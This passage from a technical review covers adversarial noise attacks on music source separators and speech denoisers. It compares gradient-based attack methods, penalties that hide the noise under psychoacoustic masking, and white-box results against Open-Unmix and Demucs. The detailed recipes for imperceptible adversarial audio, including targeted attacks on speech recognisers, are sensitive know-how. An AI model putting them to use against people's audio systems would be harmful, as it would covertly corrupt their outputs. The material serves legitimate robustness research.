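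|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 0.0316 | 0.0316 |
| After a sign step | 0.0316 | 0.0316 |
| After a gradient step | 0.0422 | 0.0300 |
| All in the first sample | 0.0424 | 0.0300 |

Under a peak limit, barely changing the second sample leaves some of the allowed change unused, while the sign step uses all of it. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports that attackers in image research likewise prefer signs under peak limits, and that raw gradients work well under energy limits.

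The 2020 study measured all its noise by DI, which is a ratio of energies and therefore puts sign steps at a disadvantage. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that the sign function is coarse. With two samples, it allows only eight directions. The best direction in the example, $(1,0)$, is one of them, but a sign step takes it only if the second entry of the gradient is exactly zero.

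How much this matters for a song depends on how uneven the gradient is. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the alignment between a sign step and the gradient $g$ by the cosine of the angle between them, which for $D$ samples is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The cosine equals 1 when all gradient entries have the same size and approaches $1/\sqrt D$ when a single entry dominates. It is 0.78 in the two-sample example and would be about 0.8 if the entries followed a bell curve. It could easily be lower for music, because a song has passages where the singer is silent and small changes to the recording may barely affect the vocal track. If only a tenth of the samples had an appreciable gradient, all of the same size, the cosine would be 0.32, and nine tenths of the noise energy would go to samples where it has almost no effect. This is a plausible reason for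 sign-based methods to do worse at equal DI, but no one appears to have measured how uneven the gradients of music separators are.

### The comparison on Open-Unmix

Takahashi and colleagues compared the three methods by attacking Open-Unmix's vocal estimates on the MUSDB18 test songs. To get different noise levels, they ran gradient descent for 300 iterations with $\lambda$ set to 90, 170, 290 and 500, and the two sign-based methods with $\epsilon$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

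With FGSM, DS stayed at around 0.4 dB however strong the noise was. Gradient descent and PGD both did much more damage, which grew with the noise level, and gradient descent did more than PGD at every level. The remaining experiments used gradient descent.

The linear approximation can't explain the FGSM result. If it held, increasing $\epsilon$ tenfold would change the output ten times as much, and DS would rise steeply. It seems more likely that the direction FGSM computes near the clean recording works poorly for noise strong enough to substantially damage the output, and that a good attack has to recompute the gradient as it moves away from the recording.

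The missing starting point matters here as well. The FGSM noise had some effect, so the gradient can't have been exactly zero. Perhaps a little random noise was added first. Or two runs of the model on the same song may have differed by a rounding error, which would be enough because the sign function turns even a gradient of $10^{-12}$ into a full step of $\epsilon$. In that case, we would learn little from the result about how well a properly started one-step attack works.

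One gradient step from a random start is enough for some other purposes, such as training a better classifier. *Virtual Adversarial Training* achieved high performance on several benchmarks with a single power iteration, perhaps because training requires only a roughly adversarial direction.

The values of $\epsilon$ also seem too large for a waveform on the usual scale of −1 to 1. FGSM moves nearly every sample by $\epsilon$, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 would add noise with an RMS level of about 0.5, which is louder than most songs and would almost certainly lower the SDR by far more than 0.4 dB. The values probably refer to another scale, such as that of the spectrogram, where Takahashi and colleagues computed some of their noise for Open-Unmix. To repeat the test, it would be better to match the resulting DI than to copy these values.

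Gradient descent's lead over PGD is harder to interpret than the two-sample example suggests, because the methods differ in more than the sign function. Gradient descent penalises the size of the noise as a whole, while PGD sets a fixed limit for each value. Takahashi and colleagues don't specify which penalty they used in this comparison. If it followed the loudness of the song, it would also have distributed the noise differently over time.

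The Adam optimiser divides each audio sample's step by a running estimate of the size of that sample's gradient, so Adam's first step is almost exactly a sign step, which moves every sample by the same amount. If the 2020 study used Adam for gradient descent, as the 2021 study did, its best-performing method shared some of the coarseness of the sign-based methods.

Evidence from speech suggests that something other than the projection limited PGD's performance. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* uses PGD without the sign function, passing the raw gradient to Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.01. After each step, the attack reduces any part of the noise that exceeds an estimated threshold of audibility. The learning rate drops by 1% whenever the loss hasn't improved for ten iterations, and the attack keeps the best noise it found rather than the last. In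 these experiments, PGD outperformed both FGSM and Lagrangian dual descent, which uses a penalty like the one in the 2020 study but adjusts the penalty's weight during the search.

The penalty method performed best on music, while projection performed best on speech. One-step attacks did badly in both comparisons, so a tester should at least use an iterative method. The 2020 study didn't compare PGD using an energy limit and raw gradients with PGD using gradient signs, with the same starting noise and number of steps. That comparison would be more informative for an attack on music judged by DI.

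### Squared error or intelligibility

The methods above work with any differentiable objective, and the choice of objective affects what kind of damage the attack does. Takahashi and colleagues mention, but don't test, two alternatives to squared error, the sum of absolute differences and SI-SNR, which is closely related to SI-SDR. Both would still require a starting perturbation, because where the two outputs coincide, the absolute difference has no well-defined gradient and SI-SNR is infinite.

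Squared error favours damage in loud passages. If the singer is 20 dB quieter in the verse than in the chorus, removing the vocals completely from one second of the verse produces a hundredth of the squared error that removing them from one second of the chorus would. An attack with a limited amount of noise therefore gains little by targeting the verse, unless noise is very effective there. Yet the usual score is a median over one-second windows, which counts both seconds equally. An attack designed to maximise the median DS would probably spread its damage more evenly, so the figures from the 2020 study may underestimate the damage possible at a given noise level.

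In speech, an attack can raise the squared error just by making the denoiser leave the background noise in, which is the worse problem mentioned in the previous section. Suppose the speech and the background noise in a recording each have energy 1, and the denoiser normally recovers the speech perfectly. If an attack makes the denoiser return the recording unchanged, the error is the background noise, which has energy 1. If it makes the denoiser return silence, the error is the missing speech, which also has energy 1. The two attacks are equally good by squared error, although many listeners could still follow the speech in the first case and would hear nothing in the second.

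The optimiser can add little error by making the model leave in background noise that is much weaker than the speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, for example, the noise has only a thousandth of the speech's energy.

The denoising study therefore maximises

$$-\mathrm{STOI}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $y$ is the clean speech and $\delta$ is the adversarial noise. Background noise that remains in the output lowers STOI too, but usually by less than losing the words does. The study's authors chose STOI because it is open-source and differentiable and because, in their attacks without a chosen target, it closely matched how intelligible the output sounded to them. They couldn't use PESQ, a well-known measure of speech quality, because its owners didn't grant them an academic licence, which wouldn't stop a real attacker.

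This objective requires the clean speech, unlike that of the 2020 study. The researchers had it because they mixed the recordings themselves, and someone who records their own voice before adding a background would also have it, but an eavesdropper with only a noisy recording would not. The denoiser's output for the unattacked recording could replace the clean speech, but the search would again have to start from a non-zero perturbation. At zero perturbation the two signals being compared would be identical, so their STOI would be at its maximum and its gradient would be zero.

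For music, this problem is smaller, because a vocal track that still contains the band is already a failed separation. An attacker who wants to disrupt a particular use, such as lyric transcription, might still do better with an objective closer to that task. A quiet guitar left in the vocal track could add a lot of squared error and still let a speech recogniser recognise most of the words.

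## Keeping the noise inaudible at low cost

All of these attacks need a penalty or a limit to keep the noise quiet. Attacks on images usually limit the l2 norm of the noise or its largest value. Neither limit depends on what the recording contains at each moment. This works badly for sound, because people can hear a faint noise in a quiet passage and miss a much stronger one in a loud passage.

### Masking

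A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, an effect called masking (unrelated to the separation masks in the first section). In frequency masking, the two sounds play together and are close in frequency, so a strong tone at 1,000 Hz hides a weak one at 990 Hz. In temporal masking, the sounds are close in time, so a drum hit hides faint sounds shortly after it and even very shortly before it. The hearing model in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* limits temporal masking to 100 milliseconds after a sound and 20 milliseconds before it.

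Suppose a song's chorus is 40 dB louder than its introduction. Noise at a constant level 40 dB below the chorus is as loud as the introduction. To get it 40 dB below the introduction, the attacker has to turn it down by 40 dB throughout the song. The noise is then 80 dB below the chorus, where much stronger noise would have gone unnoticed and done more damage.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) compared a uniform limit with masking in attacks on a speech recogniser. The uniform limit, taken from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, restricts only the largest sample of the noise. Online listeners who heard one clip at a time reported background noise in 66% of the clips with uniformly limited noise, 23% of the clips with masked noise and 19% of the clean clips. When they had to pick the more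 natural of an attacked clip and its original, they chose the original 82% of the time for the uniform limit and 66% of the time for masking.

### The short-term power ratio

Takahashi and colleagues designed a penalty that follows the loudness of the song over time. It cuts the noise and the mixture into patches of $l$ samples, computes the l2 norm of each patch, divides the noise's norm by the mixture's, and adds up the results:

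$$C_{\mathrm{STPR}}(\eta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\|\eta_n\|_2}{\|x_n\|_2}.$$

They call it the short-term power ratio (STPR). *Amicable examples for informed source separation* uses the same penalty with $l=4{,}096$, or about 93 milliseconds at 44.1 kHz, so each channel of a ten-second clip has about 108 patches.

The table shows the effect on a recording with one loud and one quiet patch, 40 dB apart.

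| | Norm in loud patch | Norm in quiet patch | l2 norm overall | STPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 10 | 0.1 | 10.0 | – |
| Even noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 1.01 |
| Shaped noise | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.024 |

The l2 norms of the two noises differ by 1%, and both noises are about 37 dB below the mixture as a whole. But in the quiet patch, the even noise is as strong as the music, while the shaped noise is 40 dB below it. The STPR of the even noise is 42 times higher than that of the shaped noise, and nearly all of it comes from the quiet patch.

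STPR is a ratio of amplitudes, despite its name. A value of 0.01 in one patch means the noise there has 1% of the music's amplitude and 0.01% of its power.

### What the penalty costs to compute

A program can compute STPR with operations that every deep-learning library provides. It squares the samples, averages them over each patch with a pooling layer, takes square roots and divides. The averages are smaller than the sums by a factor of $l$, which cancels in the ratio. The mixture's norms never change, so the program computes them only once. For ten seconds of stereo music, the penalty takes roughly two million arithmetic operations per attack step. The short-time Fourier transform of the noise alone, with the 2,048-sample window and 512-sample hop that Qin and colleagues use, takes about 200 million.

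Takahashi and colleagues contrast STPR with earlier methods that call an external MP3 encoder or estimate masking thresholds iteratively. But the thresholds don't have to take much computation. Qin and colleagues point out that they depend only on the clean recording, so a program can compute them in advance. Even 200 million operations per step should be few compared with the number needed to run a network the size of Demucs forwards and backwards.

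STPR probably saves more by making the optimisation easier. Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise a masking penalty directly because the noise started out far too strong for the thresholds. They first had to find a small perturbation that fooled the recogniser, then shape it to fit under the thresholds. Takahashi and colleagues report that STPR didn't hinder convergence, and their attack uses a single stage with a fixed penalty weight. STPR also takes only a few lines of code.

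### Why quiet patches fall silent

The gradient of STPR with respect to the noise in patch $n$ is

$$\nabla_{\eta_n}C_{\mathrm{STPR}}=\frac{1}{\|x_n\|_2}\cdot\frac{\eta_n}{\|\eta_n\|_2}.$$

The second factor always has length 1, so the penalty pulls the noise in a patch towards zero with strength $1/\|x_n\|_2$, however weak that noise already is. In the example, the strength is 0.1 in the loud patch and 10 in the quiet one. A penalty on the overall l2 norm has the gradient $\eta_n/\|\eta\|_2$ instead, so its pull on a patch fades as the noise there becomes weak compared with the noise in the other patches.

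In statistics, a penalty of this form is a weighted group lasso. It adds up the unsquared norms of groups of variables, and statisticians use it because it can set entire groups to exactly zero. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't quite achieve this, because near zero the penalty's steps keep a fixed length and overshoot. A proximal step does achieve it. After each gradient step on the attack's main objective, with step size $\alpha$ and penalty weight $\lambda$, the program applies

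$$\eta_n\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\|x_n\|_2\,\|\eta_n\|_2}\right)\eta_n .$$

With $\alpha\lambda=0.001$, this subtracts 0.01 from the noise's norm in the quiet patch and 0.0001 in the loud one. If the noise has a norm of 0.005 in both, it disappears from the quiet patch and keeps a norm of 0.0049 in the loud one.

Under the l2 penalty of the previous section, noise that the model amplifies by a factor $\sigma$ grows only if its norm starts above $\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$. With STPR, if the patches don't affect each other, each patch has its own threshold, $\lambda/(2\sigma^2\|x_n\|_2)$. For the same $\sigma$, the threshold is 100 times higher in the quiet patch than in the loud one. An example for Demucs from Takahashi and colleagues is consistent with this, since the noise is absent from the silent opening of the clip and becomes stronger as the music gets louder.

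A true power ratio, $\|\eta_n\|_2^2/\|x_n\|_2^2$, has a gradient proportional to $\eta_n$. This gradient shrinks with the noise, so the ratio would weaken the noise in quiet patches without the same tendency to remove it.

### Where the penalty fails

STPR limits the sum of the ratios but not the largest one. If the music has 100 equally loud patches, noise with 3% of the music's amplitude in every patch has an STPR of 3. Noise with three times the music's amplitude in one patch and none in the others also has an STPR of 3, but any listener would notice it. If the model amplified both noises equally, the second would change the output ten times as much. In practice, such extreme concentration is unlikely, because once the model has completely removed the vocals from a patch, more noise there can't do much more damage.

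An attack could enforce a hard limit on the noise in each patch by multiplying $\eta_n$ by $\min(1,\ \rho\|x_n\|_2/\|\eta_n\|_2)$ after every step. With $\rho=0.03$, the noise would stay at least 30 dB below the music in every patch, and the method would need about as much computation as STPR. Takahashi and colleagues didn't test this variant.

The patches are also long compared with the time before a sound during which the sound can mask noise. If a drum hit fills the last 10 milliseconds of an otherwise silent 93-millisecond patch, its energy lowers the penalty on noise throughout the patch. But the hit masks only about the 20 milliseconds before it, which leaves the noise unmasked for about 60 milliseconds. Audio engineers call a similar fault in MP3 files pre-echo. Shorter patches would reduce the problem, but the lowest string of a bass guitar takes 24 milliseconds to complete one cycle,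 and the norm of a patch much shorter than that would follow the individual swings of the wave instead of its loudness.

STPR ignores frequency. During a bass solo, a hiss at 3,000 Hz counts the same as equally strong noise near the bass note, although a low note hides little at 3,000 Hz and human hearing is very sensitive there. This matters less in a dense pop mix, where instruments cover most frequency ranges.

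The formula divides by zero wherever the mixture is digitally silent, as many songs are for a moment at the start, so an implementation needs a minimum value for $\|x_n\|_2$. One reasonable choice is the norm of the rounding noise in a 16-bit recording, about 0.0006 over 4,096 samples. The norm in the numerator also needs a small constant, because its gradient is undefined where the noise is exactly zero.

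### What listeners heard

Takahashi and colleagues compared STPR with an ordinary l2 penalty when both caused almost the same damage. The table also includes results for the helpful noise from the 2021 study, which used STPR too.

| Noise | DI | DS | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, l2 penalty | 28.83 dB | 5.25 dB | 75.9% | 67–83% |
| Adversarial, STPR | 30.33 dB | 5.23 dB | 52.8% | 43–62% |
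| Helpful, STPR | 27.8 dB | – | 51.0% | 44–58% |
| Helpful, STPR | 30.1 dB | – | 49.0% | 42–56% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the published percentages. For the adversarial noise, Takahashi and colleagues report 99 answers per method, but 12 listeners and nine clips make 108. The published figures of 75.9% and 52.8% match 82 and 57 correct answers out of 108, and no whole number out of 99 gives either figure. The intervals for the adversarial noise are therefore based on 108 answers per method. Those for the helpful noise are based on 200 answers per level. All the intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the answers as independent.

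After correction for guessing, these scores mean that listeners heard the l2 noise in about 52% of the trials and the STPR noise in about 6%. The upper end of the interval for STPR corresponds to 24%, so the test doesn't show that the noise was inaudible to everyone. The difference between the methods is much clearer, at 23 percentage points before the correction, with an interval from 11 to 36.

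The STPR noise was also 1.5 dB quieter by DI, so the test didn't isolate the effect of shaping. The noise didn't necessarily have less total energy, because DI is a median over one-second windows, and shaping can raise that median without reducing the energy. For example, if the mixture has norms of 10, 1 and 1 in three windows, noise with a norm of 0.1 in each window has a median DI of 20 dB. Noise with the same total energy, distributed in proportion to the music, has a DI of about 35 dB in every window.

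The 2021 results make it less likely that the 1.5 dB explains the difference. At a DI of 27.8 dB, the helpful noise was louder than the l2 noise of the earlier test, and 40 audio engineers still did no better than guessing. The comparison is inexact because the songs and listeners differed, and noise that helps a separator may sound different from noise that harms it.

Other evidence suggests that level is a poor guide to audibility. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers compare music clips with altered versions. The signal-to-noise ratio, which DI measures, had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the volunteers' similarity ratings and 0.26 with their choices between two altered versions. PEMO-Q, an automatic measure based on a model of hearing, reached 0.31 for the choices. These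 figures probably understate DI's usefulness for an attack on a separator, because the alterations included changes of pitch and speed, for which a signal-to-noise ratio means little. Liu and colleagues also simulated attacks with random noise and other effects instead of computing noise from a model's gradients.

### Computing a masking threshold

The methods that need more computation estimate how strong the noise can be at each frequency and moment before people hear it. Qin and colleagues start from the spectrogram of the clean recording and look in each frame for maskers, which are local peaks that are loud enough to hear in silence and are the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale measures frequency in steps that match the resolution of human hearing.

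*Disappeared Command* (2022) gives the formulas. A masker at frequency $i$ with level $p_i$ in decibels and position $b_i$ on the Bark scale sets a threshold at frequency $j$ of

$$T_{ij}=p_i-6.025-0.275\,b_i+\mathrm{SF}_{ij}.$$

The spreading function $\mathrm{SF}_{ij}$ is zero at the masker's own frequency and becomes more negative further away. A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, which is about 8.5 Bark, therefore hides other sounds at its own frequency up to about 51.6 dB. The overall threshold adds up the powers from all maskers and from the threshold in quiet, $\mathrm{ATH}_j$, which is the faintest level people can hear at that frequency in silence:

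$$\theta_j=10\log_{10}\Big(10^{\mathrm{ATH}_j/10}+\sum_i 10^{T_{ij}/10}\Big).$$

If two maskers each set a threshold of 40 dB at some frequency, together they set a threshold of 43 dB. During the bass solo described above, the threshold at 3,000 Hz would be close to the threshold in quiet, so this model would allow very little hiss. The threshold in quiet depends on the playback volume, which the attacker has to guess. Qin and colleagues set the strongest component of the recording to 96 dB.

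They use the threshold in a penalty, the average over all frequencies of

$$\max(p_\eta-\theta,\ 0),$$

where $p_\eta$ is the level of the noise. Noise below the threshold costs nothing, so the attacker can use the whole allowance, whereas STPR penalises all noise, including noise that no one could hear. An automatic rule sets the penalty's weight. Every 20 steps, the program raises the weight if the attack currently succeeds, and every 50 steps it lowers the weight if the attack fails. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a method for protecting recorded voices from speech synthesis, still uses a penalty of this form and adds an l2 limit.

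### Scaling the gradient by the headroom

Another method slows the growth of the noise as it approaches the threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls et al., 2018) takes its thresholds from the hearing model behind MP3 compression, calculates them once and stores them. At every step, the program subtracts the noise level from the threshold in each spectrogram cell to get the headroom. It then adds a tolerance in decibels, replaces negative values with zero, rescales everything to the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the gradient in each cell by the result.

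Suppose three cells have headrooms of 40, 10 and 0 dB. Without any tolerance, their gradients keep 100%, 25% and 0% of their size. A tolerance of 20 dB raises the values to 60, 30 and 20 dB. If another cell in the recording has used up its tolerance and counts as zero, the three gradients keep 100%, 50% and 33% of their size, so noise that has already reached the threshold can still grow.

Lowering this tolerance makes the attack much less accurate. Schönherr and colleagues ran the attack for 500 steps on speech recordings and measured the recogniser's word error rate against the attacker's chosen sentence. The rate was 2% without thresholds, 11% with a tolerance of 40 dB, 36% with 20 dB and 138% with zero. It can exceed 100% because the recogniser can insert extra words. On average, the noise exceeded the thresholds by 10.1 dB when the attack did not use them, 5.5 dB with a tolerance of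 20 dB and 3.1 dB with zero.

Music hid the noise better, with the noise exceeding the thresholds by an average of 3.4 dB at a tolerance of 20 dB and 2.0 dB at a tolerance of zero. This is encouraging for hiding noise in songs, although the target was a speech recogniser, which is very different from a separator.

The method doesn't guarantee that the noise stays below the threshold. A single step can push the noise above it, and once the scaled gradient in a cell is zero, it can't reduce the noise there. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* therefore combines headroom scaling with the energy limit from the previous section.

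That study varied the tolerance while keeping the energy limit fixed. It estimated audibility with POLQA, an automatic speech quality rating where higher values mean the attacked recording sounds closer to the original. The figures below are for the enhancer that predicts clean speech directly. An error rate of 0.20 means 20 word errors per 100 words of the attacker's sentence.

| Headroom scaling | Energy limit | Error rate | POLQA | Mixture-to-noise ratio |
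|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.15 | 2.72 | 8.2 dB |
| Tolerance 20 dB | 10 | 0.20 | 3.19 | 12.9 dB |
| Tolerance 0 dB | 10 | 1.37 | 2.55 | 7.9 dB |
| Tolerance 20 dB | 6 | 0.45 | 4.03 | 21.2 dB |

A tolerance of 20 dB made the noise quieter, raised the quality rating, and made the attack only slightly less accurate. With no tolerance, the attack failed and the rating was lower than without headroom scaling. Perhaps the failing attack kept producing large gradients, which drove the noise up to its energy limit. Lowering the energy limit from 10 to 6 improved the rating more than adding headroom scaling did, but it also reduced the attack's accuracy more. The speech-enhancement study included no listening test, so these ratings are the only evidence of how audible its noise was.

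### Clipping to a lowered threshold

The denoising study enforces its limit directly. After each step, the program computes the spectrogram of the noise and compares each cell with its threshold. If the level $p_\eta$ is above the threshold $\theta$, it multiplies the cell by

$$10^{(\theta-p_\eta)/20}$$

and leaves the phase unchanged. Noise at 42 dB in a cell with a threshold of 30 dB, for example, keeps a quarter of its amplitude. Because neighbouring frames overlap, clipping each cell separately doesn't necessarily give the closest permitted waveform, but it takes one simple formula and needs no penalty weight.

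Listeners in earlier studies could still detect noise at the thresholds calculated with the hearing model, so the denoising study lowers all thresholds by 12 dB. This limits the noise to a quarter of the amplitude allowed by the original thresholds.

The study also adds temporal masking, which Qin and colleagues left out. A sound's masking threshold falls to 37% of its full value 50 milliseconds after the sound, and to 20% just 10 milliseconds before it. The study's frames are 16 milliseconds apart, so a sound can raise the threshold in six later frames but only one earlier frame. Where several thresholds apply to the same cell, the program uses the highest.

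The study tested thresholds lowered by 8, 12 and 16 dB. In its comparison sample, the 8 dB setting left a crackle that disappeared as the thresholds were lowered further. On average, even the 16 dB setting allowed substantial damage, and the choice of setting mattered most when the recording had little background noise to mask the added noise. Listeners in the ABX test did not do significantly better than chance, but that test used the 16 dB setting and faster-fading temporal masking. Its result is therefore little evidence of how audible the noise was at the 12 dB setting used in the main experiments.

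### What the extra modelling buys

The denoising study also compared five constraints by attacking a version of Demucs trained to remove noise, using one speech recording and 5,000 steps. It loosened the first three until each attack did at least as much damage as the full method. The last column gives the STOI of the model's output minus that of its input, so a more negative value means the model made the speech less intelligible.

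| Constraint | Setting | Change in STOI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude in any spectrogram cell | 0.04 | about −1.1 |
| l2 norm of the spectrogram | 18 | about −1.1 |
| Frequency masking | Thresholds lowered by 8.4 dB | about −1.1 |
| Frequency masking, as in Qin and colleagues | Thresholds not lowered | about −1.4 |
| Frequency and temporal masking | Thresholds lowered by 12 dB | about −1.1 |

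Without temporal masking, the attack needed thresholds 3.6 dB higher, or about 50% more amplitude, to do the same damage. Attacks under the two norm limits also did enough damage, but they left noise at frequencies and moments where it stood out. The unlowered thresholds produced the most audible noise, but that attack also did more damage, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The result for the l2 norm agrees with the listening test on music. However, the five-way comparison covers a single recording, and the researchers judged audibility by ear themselves.

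The extra modelling doesn't have to make an attack slow. Schönherr and colleagues needed less than two minutes on a desktop processor to attack a ten-second recording. The denoising study's attacks took much longer, but they ran for thousands of steps, so most of that time was probably spent running the models. The main drawbacks of a masking threshold are that it complicates the code, requires a guess about the playback volume and, when used with headroom scaling or a penalty like Qin and colleagues', makes the optimisation harder to tune.

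None of these studies compared STPR with a masking threshold in a listening test. With STPR, listeners were close to guessing for a dense mix at around 30 dB, so a masking threshold could help there mainly by allowing stronger noise. A threshold should help more with sparse music, such as a solo instrument, where STPR is weak because it ignores frequency.

One compromise would be to compute STPR separately in several frequency bands and add up the ratios. This would take little computation, with one short-time Fourier transform per step and no hearing model, and it would heavily penalize the 3,000 Hz hiss during the bass solo. Each band would need its own floor, and the penalty would be stricter than necessary in an empty band next to a loud one, because the loud band would mask some of the noise.

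## How music separators fail, and whether the noise carries over to other models

Takahashi and colleagues attacked the vocal estimates of Open-Unmix and Demucs on the MUSDB18 test songs, using the published weights of both models. The noise they added had 1.4% of the music's amplitude (a DI of 37 dB).

### White-box results

| Model | Noise computed on | DI | SDR loss (DS) | SIR loss | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
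| Open-Unmix | Spectrogram | 37.04 dB | 2.66 dB | 3.72 dB | 0.01 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Waveform | 36.70 dB | 2.50 dB | 4.14 dB | 0.04 dB |
| Demucs | Waveform | 37.08 dB | 5.83 dB | 14.13 dB | 0.03 dB |

Adding the noise to a finished vocal track would degrade it by less than 0.05 dB, so nearly all of the damage comes from the models' response to the noise.

Takahashi and colleagues report these losses but not the SDRs before and after the attack. *Amicable examples for informed source separation* reports vocal SDRs without an attack of 6.65 dB for Open-Unmix and 6.71 dB for Demucs, on ten-second clips from the same test songs. Subtracting the losses leaves about 4.0 dB and 0.9 dB. These are rough estimates, because all the figures are medians and the two studies may not have used the same excerpts. A silent vocal track would have an SDR of 0 dB, since the error would be the missing singing,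 so by these estimates Demucs's vocal track under attack was hardly closer to the real vocals than silence.

Open-Unmix can probably lose almost as much as Demucs if the noise is louder. In the listening test described in the previous section, noise at 30.33 dB caused a loss of 5.23 dB. Takahashi and colleagues don't name the model, but it was probably Open-Unmix, because Demucs lost slightly more than that to much quieter noise. The noise in the listening test had 2.2 times the amplitude of the noise used on Demucs, but most listeners still couldn't hear it.

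### Spectrogram noise and waveform noise

An attacker can compute noise for Open-Unmix by backpropagating through the short-time Fourier transform to the samples, which gives a waveform directly. The attacker can also stop backpropagating at the spectrogram, change the magnitudes there, and convert the result to a waveform.

Converting the magnitudes back to a waveform is not exact, because the frames of a spectrogram overlap and an arbitrary set of magnitudes usually matches no waveform. Takahashi and colleagues used the Griffin–Lim algorithm, which converts back and forth between waveform and spectrogram, restoring the wanted magnitudes each time, until the waveform's own magnitudes are close to them. A repeat of the test would need to start the algorithm from the mixture's own phases, because random phases would produce a waveform nearly uncorrelated with the original, with a DI of about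 −3 dB instead of 37 dB.

The spectrogram noise was 0.34 dB quieter and lowered the SDR by 0.16 dB more, so Takahashi and colleagues call it slightly more effective. But the waveform noise did more damage as measured by SIR. Differences this small could come from the optimiser. The waveform search can reach any waveform that Griffin–Lim can produce, so it should be able to do at least as well if it runs long enough. The more useful result is that the spectrogram noise still worked after conversion to a waveform.

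### Why Demucs may be weaker

At the same noise level, Demucs lost more than twice as many decibels of SDR as Open-Unmix. Takahashi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of a time-domain model with a frequency-domain model, but the two also differ in many other ways. Demucs relies mainly on convolutions and Open-Unmix on LSTMs, and only Open-Unmix has a Wiener filter and a separate network for each stem. PyTorch's *Open-Unmix* also describes each network as internally masking its input, whereas Demucs generates its output directly.

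Some of these differences could protect Open-Unmix. Its networks receive only magnitudes, so noise that shifts only the phase in a spectrogram cell cannot change their estimates. Demucs receives the waveform, so it can respond to changes in both magnitude and phase.

The Wiener filter may also reduce the damage. For example, an attack might make the vocal network estimate vocals of energy 1 in a spectrogram cell that contains only a guitar, also of energy 1. If the network for "other" still correctly estimates energy 1, a simple Wiener filter gives each stem half of the cell's amplitude, so the guitar that leaks into the vocal track has a quarter of the energy it would have without the filter.

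An attacker who computes gradients through the filter can anticipate this and lower the "other" estimate in the same cell. It isn't clear that the 2020 attack computed gradients this way. According to the project's page on the Python package index (PyPI), a fully differentiable version of the filter came out in February 2021, after the study. Takahashi and colleagues may have written their own version, or they may have attacked the vocal network alone and applied the filter afterwards, in which case their results would understate how vulnerable Open-Unmix is. With the current release, it is easy to check whether attacking through the filter does more damage.

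Two models can't show which of these differences matters. White-box attacks on two more would help.

| | Works on the spectrogram | Works on the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly recurrent | Open-Unmix: 2.66 dB | – |
| Mainly convolutional | D3Net: no white-box result | Demucs: 5.83 dB; Conv-TasNet: no white-box result |

*Amicable examples for informed source separation* tests D3Net, a convolutional separator that works on spectrograms. If D3Net's separation quality fell about as much as Demucs's under a white-box attack, waveform input could hardly be the main cause of Demucs's drop. A drop about as large as Open-Unmix's would make convolutions an unlikely explanation. Conv-TasNet would help separate the effect of waveform input from that of direct output, because it takes a waveform but applies an explicit mask.

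### What happens to the other stems

Takahashi and colleagues computed the noise to change only the vocals, then measured all four stems. The last two columns below combine their results with the clean scores from the 2021 clips, so the attacked scores are again approximate.

| Stem | Open-Unmix loss | Demucs loss | Demucs, clean SDR | Demucs, attacked SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocals | 2.66 dB | 5.83 dB | 6.71 dB | 0.9 dB |
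| Other | 0.67 dB | 3.19 dB | 2.41 dB | −0.8 dB |
| Drums | 0.14 dB | 1.30 dB | 5.92 dB | 4.6 dB |
| Bass | 0.06 dB | 0.09 dB | 5.31 dB | 5.2 dB |

Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the separation of an instrument degrades more when its frequencies overlap with those of the target. This fits the results for the bass, which is mostly far below the voice, and for "other", which contains guitars and keyboards in the singer's range. It fits the drums less well, because snares and cymbals cover much of the voice's frequency range, yet the drums degraded far less than "other". Perhaps the instruments also have to sound at the same moments as the voice, or resemble it in some other way.

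Défossez and colleagues found that Demucs lets sound bleed between stems even without an attack, especially between the vocals and "other". The attack may therefore worsen an existing mistake. Singing that ends up in "other" instead of the vocal track damages both stems.

The design of the models could explain why Open-Unmix has less spill. Demucs produces all four stems from the same internal representation, so noise that changes the vocals can easily change the other stems. Open-Unmix uses a separate network for each stem, so the noise has to affect the other networks separately or reach their stems through the Wiener filter.

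A stem's loss in SDR depends on how much error it already had, as well as on how much sound moved between the stems. Adding singing with energy 0.2 to a stem lowers its SDR by 3 dB if its error already has energy 0.2, but by only 1 dB if the error has energy 0.8. "Other" had the lowest clean SDR, so its loss of 3.19 dB probably represents a lot of misplaced sound.

Three non-target stems are too few to test the frequency explanation. A better test would attack each stem in turn and measure how much the stems overlap in each song's spectrogram. If the explanation is right, noise aimed at the bass should damage the drums most in songs where the bass and the kick drum play together.

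Karaoke software can make a backing track by subtracting the estimated vocals from the song, so noise that degrades the vocals also degrades the backing track. Apart from the tiny added noise, the error in the backing track is the error in the vocals with its sign reversed. A loss of 5.83 dB in the vocals therefore means a loss of about 5.83 dB in the backing track, regardless of how the noise affects the model's own estimates of the instruments. The backing track still has the higher SDR of the two when the accompaniment is louder than the singing.

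### What the damage sounds like

Takahashi and colleagues found that the attack suppressed the target or made more of the other instruments leak into its track. They didn't find irrelevant artificial noise, although the objective allows it. The attack maximises the squared change in the output, and a steady hiss would change the output as much as an equally loud guitar.

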